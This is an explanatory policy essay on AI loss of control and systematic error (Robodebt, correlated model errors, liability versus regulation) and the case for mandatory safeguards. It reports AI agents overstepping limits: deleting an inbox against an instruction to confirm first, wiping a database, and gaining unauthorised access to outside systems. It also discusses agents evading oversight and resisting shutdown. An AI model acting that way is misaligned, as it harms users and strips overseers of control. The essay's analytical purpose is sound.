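# Loss of control and systematic error in AI: the risk-based case for mandatory safeguards

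## What do regulators mean by loss of control and systematic error?

Loss of control and systematic error are two risks that lawmakers cite when they propose binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A systematic error has a common cause and recurs in the same direction across many cases, so one flaw in a widely used system can produce thousands of wrong decisions. European guidance, a Californian statute and a US Senate bill now use the term "loss of control", but they define it quite differently. The term "systematic error" rarely appears in law.

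A small case of loss of control happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an AI assistant called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It started deleting her inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her instruction had worked as a safeguard on a small test list but failed on the full inbox. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the software lost the instruction during "context compaction", which condenses a long working history to fit the model's limited memory.

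Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, is an example of the second kind, and it needed no modern AI. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, the scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If that figure differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt. The calculation was right for people on steady pay. But a person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then had no income and claimed benefits in the second half, was treated as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. About 526,000 people received debt notices.

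### The basic vocabulary

OpenClaw is an AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text. An agent runs on a model, the trained program that does the predicting and planning. The rules on loss of control mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which lawmakers usually identify by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, once its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

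Computing power is a rough proxy for capability. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, wrote it with 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers training an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training looked the same as learning to fetch the coin. Misalignment is the usual explanation for how people might lose control of an AI system, but it isn't the only one. By Yue's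 account, the inbox agent had lost an instruction, which is closer to an ordinary software fault.

A mandatory safeguard is a protective measure that the law requires, such as testing before release, human oversight, incident reporting, or a means of shutdown. For example, the law could require a stop command that works from a phone.

### Three definitions of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts and recommends no policy. The Code of Practice is closer to law, since companies may sign it as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be law if Congress passed it. The inbox case shows fairly well how the three definitions differ.

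| Text | What counts | Must control be beyond regaining? | Does the inbox case count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | One or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes, or extremely costly to regain | No |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | Risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model | No | Arguably on the wording, but not on the Code's test of scale |
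| U.S. Senate, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any one of seven kinds of behaviour by an AI system | No | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues deliberately define "loss of control" narrowly. They cover today's misbehaving systems in a separate chapter on reliability and reserve the term for scenarios in which an AI system has much greater capabilities and uses them to undermine oversight. Their 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left unclear whether an event counts if people can recover, but only slowly and at great expense. The 2026 wording, "extremely costly or impossible", includes such events.

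Because of the word "reliably", the EU definition, read literally, covers any occasion on which a model does something its user told it not to do. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's database against instructions, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. They argue that the definition cannot be meant to cover these cases, and the Code's structure supports them. The Code lists loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks, and every systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Difficulty of reversal is only a "contributing" characteristic, so the definition excludes small events but includes recoverable ones if they are large enough.

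The bill has no such limit. An AI system is in a "loss-of-control scenario" if it acts against its instructions or programming, departs from its operators' rules, changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues different goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Any one of the seven conditions is enough, and only the last mentions harm, so a chatbot that replies in French when asked for English qualifies under the first.

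The bill uses "loss of control" mainly as a category of data. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems and estimate how likely such incidents are. Developers would be fined at least $1 million a day for staying out of the testing programme or releasing a model without taking part, whatever the tests find. A broad definition therefore wouldn't lead to fines for trivial faults, but it would make the estimates hard to interpret. Every model sometimes disobeys an instruction, so the measured likelihood of "loss of control" would be near 100% for all of them.

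Other industries' definitions of "loss of control" offer little help in defining it for AI. Stix and colleagues found that the phrase can mean an aircraft deviating from its intended flight path in aviation, a vehicle skidding away from the driver's line in the car industry, and unauthorized access to personal data in cybersecurity.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues propose grading events instead of using a single cut-off. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They placed each on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting any process it has already started.

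Deviation, the mildest degree, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Stix and colleagues set its upper limit at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of what makes a cyberattack on data a national-level event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. In one, which they take from Kalra and Boudreaux (2025), an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction, and accounts for the other four scenarios. Stix and colleagues would reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees. The inbox case is a very small deviation.

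The grading provides useful vocabulary, but the measurement behind it is weak. Stix and colleagues used economic cost as the proxy for severity and, because the scenarios contained so little information about duration, used the same number for persistence. The graph's two axes therefore show the same thing. An AI program that did almost no damage but that nobody could remove would have no place on the graph, although many people would call it a loss of control. Stix and colleagues also infer that the term excludes small events because none of the 12 scenarios cost less than about $30 billion. But small events may be missing because people tend not to write scenarios about them. They describe the boundaries as inexact.

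Their method also leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their affairs little by little, because its outcome is too uncertain to quantify. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, count it among the main concerns, at the opposite extreme from an AI system that rapidly copies itself beyond its developer's control. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system does something that undermines control, such as disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions or essential services that they can no longer steer it in practice, even though no system has resisted them. For example, a hospital that has let its manual scheduling lapse could switch off its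 scheduling software only by cancelling operations.

The legal texts mostly address active loss of control. All seven items in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill describe something an AI system does, so the bill doesn't cover passive loss. The EU definition starts from what humans are able to do and could extend to passive loss, but the causes it lists, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking, are also causes of active loss.

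### Systematic error

Robodebt was a different failure from either, because people controlled the system throughout but its calculation was wrong. Officials could have ended income averaging at any time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reports that the government persisted with it until November 2019, although public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016.

The contrast with random error is easiest to see in symbols. Suppose the error in case *i* is *b* + *eᵢ*, where *b* is the same in every case and *eᵢ* varies independently around zero. Over *n* cases the average error is

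*b* + (*e₁* + *e₂* + … + *eₙ*) / *n*

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero because overestimates and underestimates offset one another. The first term, *b*, is the systematic error, and it stays the same however many cases are handled. It can also differ between groups. In Robodebt, it was zero for people on steady pay and large for many people whose earnings came in bursts.

A clerk's slips cancel out only in the total, which doesn't help a person who was overcharged. A review probably will, since a second clerk is unlikely to make the same slip. A faulty formula gives the same wrong answer every time it is run, so review helps only if the reviewer uses a different method. The same problem arises when supposedly independent AI systems tend to fail on the same cases, which researchers call correlated errors.

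Statisticians call a systematic error a "bias", and this causes confusion, because in law and ordinary speech bias usually means discrimination. The two overlap without being the same. A system that overstates everyone's debt by a tenth is systematically wrong and treats no group worse than another. A system can also predict accurately and still discriminate, if it relies on a characteristic that the law forbids it to use. The EU Code keeps them apart, listing "discriminatory bias" and "lack of performance reliability" as separate tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk. (Systemic risk, despite the similar word, is a third thing: it concerns the scale of a harm, whatever pattern of error produced it.)

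Legislators seldom define "systematic error". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines fifteen terms, including "scheming behavior", but not this one. Laws instead address the idea through duties about quality. The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, those with a listed sensitive use or a safety function, to be suitably accurate and robust, and to be designed so that humans can oversee them effectively. Under such rules, a formula like Robodebt's would raise a problem of accuracy, as well as one of oversight if an official approved its output unread. No one would have to prove that the error was systematic. But a system can meet an accuracy duty on average despite a fault that affects only one kind of case, as Robodebt's income averaging affected people with irregular pay.

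### Why the wording matters

A broad definition of loss of control includes ordinary malfunctions. Stix and colleagues worry that if every disobedient chatbot counts as a loss of control, the false alarms will lead officials to stop listening and give sceptics good reason to call the subject inflated. Still, they accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, so a regulator who ignores them loses information.

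The narrow definition has the opposite fault, because a legal duty based on it could begin too late for anyone to carry out. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, define the risk much as Bengio and colleagues do. They note that loss of control can be fully observed only after it has happened, when restoring control may no longer be feasible.

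Lawmakers can tie duties to something that precedes a loss of control. The EU Code does this when it calls for companies to examine capabilities such as evading human oversight or self-replicating. The difficulty is then choosing a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains hard to say when a model is likely enough to undermine control that mitigation should be mandatory. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends different legal obligations for each degree of loss of control, which seems right. A broad definition can work for a duty to report incidents, because a regulator can set trivial reports aside, but an order to withdraw a model from the market needs a much narrower one.

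## How does the argument move from these risks to mandatory safeguards?

Showing that a risk exists is only the start of a case for regulating it. Societies leave many risks to lawsuits, insurance and the good sense of the people who create them, so anyone who wants binding duties for AI developers has to explain why those would fall short here. Set out in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. Loss of control or systematic error in AI could cause severe harm.
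2. Some of that harm would be permanent.
3. Developers would not bear its full cost.
4. People outside the companies cannot see the risk.
5. Liability and voluntary promises leave a gap.
6. Workable safeguards exist.
7. The benefit of those safeguards exceeds their cost.

If all seven hold, the law should require the safeguards.

The first six are mostly empirical, although they require a judgement about what counts as "severe" or "workable". The seventh is partly a value judgement, because comparing benefit with cost means putting a price on lives and deciding whether a permanent loss counts for more than a temporary one of the same size. The conclusion also relies on a value judgement that advocates seldom state, which is that a government may make a company spend money to protect strangers whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Few people object to that for aircraft or medicines,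 but they disagree about how sure the government should be before it acts.

The argument for mandatory safeguards would fail if no safeguard worked. Another premise is that people could not repair all the harm, but the argument would still hold without it, though less strongly.

### Liability or regulation?

The usual test for whether lawsuits are enough comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The paper compares liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, with safety regulation, which requires precautions in advance. Which is better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

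Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more than regulators, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. This is awkward for advocates of AI rules, who stress how little outsiders can see. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting loss of control from public information and concluded that many of the most telling signs are in private company data, such as internal logs. A regulator without that data could easily require the wrong precautions. But the same lack of information weakens lawsuits, since a victim has to show what went wrong. The law can also reduce the problem by requiring companies to report what they know.

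The developers' own knowledge is also incomplete. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

A company cannot lose more than it has, so it has little financial reason to prevent the part of a harm that exceeds its assets. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not pay in full for the harm it causes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed investors to rescue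 them.

The figures for those last two are out of date. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, though such commitments are obligations as well as a sign of wealth. The $20 billion figure measures what insurers can cover, which may be far less than the harm. A catastrophe costing several trillion dollars would exceed any developer's assets, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim.

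In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) noted that victims may not sue when a harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. Systematic error often spreads harm thinly. Someone overcharged $200 by a faulty program will rarely hire a lawyer, although a class action can combine many such claims. Tracing is more of a problem for loss of control, for example if an agent has copied itself to other machines or a stranger has modified a freely available model. But a visible disaster with a known developer would attract many lawsuits.

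Liability costs little to administer when harm is rare, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator needs staff every year. But rules for frontier models would cover few companies (the EU Code was drafted with 5 to 15 in mind), and checking one formula before its release costs much less than hearing hundreds of thousands of complaints about it.

The four conditions favour regulation quite strongly for catastrophic harm and less clearly for small, everyday harms. Writers who disagree about regulation accept much of this. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks liability is reasonably well suited to harms that arise when people and businesses use AI, but questions whether it should have any role in governing the development of frontier models. Ball would use private governance there instead. *Certified Safe*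 (2024), which argues for government approval of frontier models, also doubts liability, but for a different reason. It argues that the possible harms are too unpredictable for the threat of lawsuits to make developers take enough care.

### A worked example

Shavell's model shows how limited assets change a company's decision. A company spends *x* on care, and its chance of causing an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. The accident would do harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

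*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*

The company has assets *y*, and if it causes harm there is a chance *q* that somebody sues. It therefore minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If a suit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are the same and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the company spends too little.

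Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. Society's expected gain is

0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million

which is twice the cost. But a firm with only $10 billion to lose gains

0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million

and declines. It would decline even a perfect safeguard at this price, since removing the whole 0.2% risk would save it only $20 million. A firm with more than $50 billion to lose, and certain of being sued, would buy the original safeguard without any law. So a mandate would change the behaviour of the smaller firm and merely confirm what the larger one already does.

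Suppose the safeguard cuts the risk by only 0.04 percentage points. Society's expected gain falls to $40 million, and a law requiring the safeguard would waste $10 million a year. The safeguard breaks even at a cut of 0.05 points. Someone who thinks a permanent loss should count double would still want the safeguard at 0.04 points, because they would value the gain at $80 million.

The regulator could hardly learn from experience which of these cases is real. A 0.2% yearly chance means one disaster every 500 years on average, so nobody could observe whether a safeguard had halved that chance. The regulator would have to estimate the effect from tests, theory and expert judgement, and much of the dispute over catastrophic loss of control is about whether such estimates deserve any trust.

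In Shavell's model, combining regulation with liability works better than regulation alone unless the incentive from liability is very weak. The legal minimum can then be lower than regulation alone would need, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies beyond it. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all. As a result, safe companies spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little, though this matters less when the companies are alike. Frontier developers are few and do similar work, so a uniform standard suits them better than it suits the hospitals, banks and welfare agencies that use AI in their decisions.

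Inability to pay may not be the main reason developers take too little care. Trout gives more weight to the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy without paying for it, and overconfidence among founders. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that developers would own jointly and that would monitor their precautions. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. The proposal shows that the first five premises could all be true and still leave open what the law should require. A duty to insure is also a mandate, but it leaves most of the technical choices to the insurer.

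### From a 2023 proposal to a 2026 demand

An early and detailed version of the argument for frontier models came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They described three problems:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release.
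- Developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm.
- Models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. In early 2023, users posted Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its limited release to researchers.

Many existing and proposed rules applied to particular uses of AI, such as policing. Anderljung and colleagues argued that these would miss some of the most severe risks, because a general-purpose model can cause harm in areas that no regulator oversees, and someone can steal it before release. They therefore proposed rules for development as well as use, including safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement.

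They were cautious about timing because the models then in use did not yet appear to pose the severe dangers they had in mind. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches seemed inadequate. They warned that premature rules could be badly designed and hard to change, burden safety research, and strengthen the largest companies. In effect, they proposed setting standards and gathering information first, then adding stricter enforcement if the evidence called for it.

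Two years later, Anderljung co-wrote a more definite recommendation. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) proposed that Britain create a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. They noted that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate such development but had not yet done so.

Support for mandatory safeguards grew in the summer of 2026, including among the companies that would have to comply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI. Later that month, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for "mandatory safety testing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead presented wide access to powerful AI as the safeguard, arguing that it would stop a few companies and governments from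 controlling the future.

On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined 19 other organisations and five individuals in a letter to the US Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. They asked that any federal law, at a minimum, let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further.

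Anderljung and colleagues treated evasion of human control as something future models might do. The coalition considered the matter settled by a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped oversight. Its letter relies on severe harm, the public's inability to see inside the companies, and the weakness of voluntary promises. It does not discuss liability, estimate costs, or offer evidence that audits would have prevented the incidents. These gaps are forgivable in a two-page letter, but a senator who accepted all of it would still need an argument for the last two premises.

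### The record of voluntary commitments

Companies have sometimes gone well beyond what the law required. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

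These are real gains in visibility. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, evaluators can look and warn without being able to stop anything, and a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it.

The main evidence against relying on companies' promises is that their safety standards can depend partly on those of their competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its written safety policy, has stated since April 2025 that the company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The conditions include giving public notice and keeping overall risk from rising meaningfully. The policy doesn't prove that OpenAI has relaxed any safeguards.

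In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down.

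Such statements are only partly admissions against interest, since a large company can gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals more. Companies' political spending can also conflict with their statements. When OpenAI published policy proposals in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that they were a real improvement on earlier ones (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026). But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that has the backing of OpenAI executives and lobbies for policies the industry likes.

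In November 2026, OpenAI tried to address the competition problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry, with a common measure of perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on how far their systems may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

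Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be an imperfect measure for such limits. A limit based on it could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and can make it more capable without improving its text prediction.

OpenAI's proposals show that a leading developer is willing to discuss a common limit in public, but they are not binding. An agreement would need rivals to join, someone to check the figures and some consequence for exceeding the limit. A company that stayed out could overtake those that joined. Binding law addresses that problem within one country, but it cannot directly bind developers elsewhere.

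### What each risk contributes

Loss of control and systematic error support different parts of the argument for mandatory safeguards, though advocates often present them as two reasons for the same safeguards.

| Premise | Systematic error | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Already documented | Much larger possible loss, but no catastrophe so far |
| Permanence | Often partly repairable, for example by refunds | Possibly total |
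| Cost to others | Falls on people about whom the system makes decisions | Could exceed any company's assets |
| Visibility | Comparing many outcomes can reveal it | Much of the evidence is in developers' private data |
| Gap in liability | Many small claims | One enormous claim, or nobody left to bring it |

Systematic error has better evidence of harm than loss of control, including the 526,000 people who received Robodebt debt notices, but the economic case for regulating it is less clear. Trout finds few signs that developers take too little care over frequent, small accidents, and insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen so far. But insurers commonly cap what they will pay for a single underlying error, however many people sue over it. In Trout's example, a data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits, and the insurer pays no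 more than its $5 million limit for one claim. The same kind of cap can apply when one systematic error causes thousands of small harms.

Customers also have less influence than usual over such errors. A government agency buys the benefits system, while the people it misjudges never chose it and cannot switch to another supplier. Robodebt fits Shavell's test poorly, because a government ran it and could certainly afford to pay. The government lacked the will to stop it, so the case supports independent review better than it supports any rule based on a company's limited assets.

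For loss of control, by contrast, the economic case for acting beforehand is strong if the danger is real, because nobody could pay for the worst outcomes and, as Bollinger and colleagues observe, regulators who learn from experience may not get a second attempt. The weak point is the probability, and Robodebt's wrong debt notices are no evidence that an AI system could escape its developer's control. Equally, a legislator who dismisses loss of control as science fiction still has good reason to require accuracy tests for software that decides who owes the state money.

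## How do AI errors become systematic, and what harm have they done?

AI errors can come to share a cause by four main routes, some of which are much harder to notice than others.

In the simplest case, an error becomes systematic because one system makes many decisions. If someone writes or trains a program with a mistaken assumption and an agency installs that program, the assumption applies to every file, as it did in Robodebt.

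A fault in one model can also reach several products built on it. A recruiter, a bank and an insurer may buy software from three suppliers and believe their systems are independent, when all three suppliers have adapted the same model. Customers cannot always check whether their suppliers share a model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that one model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two.

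Models built by different teams can make the same errors if they learn from similar data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, give the example of a small group of qualified people missing from a shared training sample. If the group makes up a fraction *g* of the population, the probability that a random sample of *m* people includes none of them is (1 − *g*)^*m*. For a group of one in 1,000 and a sample of 1,000 people, that is about 37%. Every model trained on such a sample may then reject the same qualified people, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Retraining on the same sample cannot fix this, but a sample of 5,000 people reduces the chance of missing the group to under 1%.

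Finally, the output of one decision can become an input to the next. If a program flags a benefits claim as suspicious and the flag stays on the person's file, another program may later treat it as evidence. Automated checking can make this worse. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark the answers of others, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Mistakes that pass such a check can then enter records or training data.

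### What correlation does to the number of errors

Suppose a system makes *n* decisions, each with probability *p* of being wrong. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The expected number of errors is *np* for any value of *ρ*. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from the expected one, does depend on *ρ*. Each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of decisions adds *ρp*(1 − *p*). The total is

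*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures a typical distance from the expected number of errors. The results below are for a million decisions with a 1% error rate.

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10,000 | About 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | About 9,950 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 10,000 | About 99,500 |

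With independent errors, the total will almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300, and an agency can plan its appeals staff for that range. With full correlation, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of a million. In the middle case, the odds depend on how the errors cluster. If the underlying error rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for this kind of problem, there is roughly a 5% chance of more than 30,000 errors. With independent errors, a total that high would be about 200 standard deviations above the average.

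Correlation makes the worst case worse without changing the average, so a regulator who looked only at average accuracy would rate all three systems the same. Even a small correlation can have a large effect, because the formula multiplies it by the number of decisions. At a million decisions, a correlation of 0.0001 makes the standard deviation ten times larger.

Correlated errors also matter to a person who applies to several places. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will reject about one good applicant in 3,000. If they use the same model, all five will reject one in five.

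### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Buying from several developers protects against correlated errors only if their models fail on different cases. Kim and colleagues tested this with three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and 20 models scoring 1,800 résumé-job pairs. On the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

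On the data set covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On the larger set, where most questions had ten options, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, the market will offer less real variety as models improve.

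These percentages measure whether a second system would catch the first one's mistake. They differ from the *ρ* in the variance formula, which concerns different cases handled by one system.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found something similar in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, estimated the probability of 568 events that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This measure probably exaggerates how similar the models' errors are, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even three unrelated forecasters would show some correlation if they were all cautious. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus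 and found none, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Some questions are hard for everyone. If two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will often agree without having influenced each other or shared any parts. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the multiple-choice data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

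Jo and colleagues then showed how this correction can mislead. They trained 40 models of one type, random forests, to predict people's incomes. The models were bound to resemble one another, yet they looked uncorrelated when analysed alone. The calculation had classed certain cases as difficult when they were difficult only for random forests. The correlation appeared after they added other types of model for comparison. The same could be true of today's language models, since nobody has a very different set of equally capable models to compare them with. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

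When an agency uses a second AI system to check its first, the check misses any error that both systems make, whatever the cause. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If both systems fail because the cases are hard, a law requiring a variety of suppliers would achieve little. If they fail because the models share a weakness, a different kind of system, or a person with access to other evidence, might catch the error.

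### Does a shared algorithm make outcomes worse?

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that plant a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without the sudden, unexpected failure that people usually worry about.

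In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next candidate on the same list. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm has its own ranking of the remaining candidates and may find a good one whom the first firm's evaluator ranked too low.

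When a hiring algorithm is only slightly better than human evaluators, the loss of a second, independent judgment when two firms both use it can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Yet each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and the combined quality of the people they hire goes down.

The loss was small in the examples that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated. With three candidates, it could reach about 4% under one common assumption about how rankings go wrong. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale of 0 to 1. Under another standard assumption about ranking errors, monoculture had no effect. The loss can be much larger in some versions of the model, where a bad hire costs a firm more than the worker produces. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper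 limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". It does not settle the question for other kinds of market.

Critics also complain that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. But all the simulated firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

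Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the complaint as critics usually put it. (Raghavan is also an author of the 2021 paper and of the work with Jo.) If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job however many algorithms the firms use. In a smaller example with three candidates and two firms, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings by a shared algorithm and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations of rankings by two separate algorithms, which is one in three either way. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms can together collect more information than one of equal quality, but point out that a single system could combine them all, if that proved practical.

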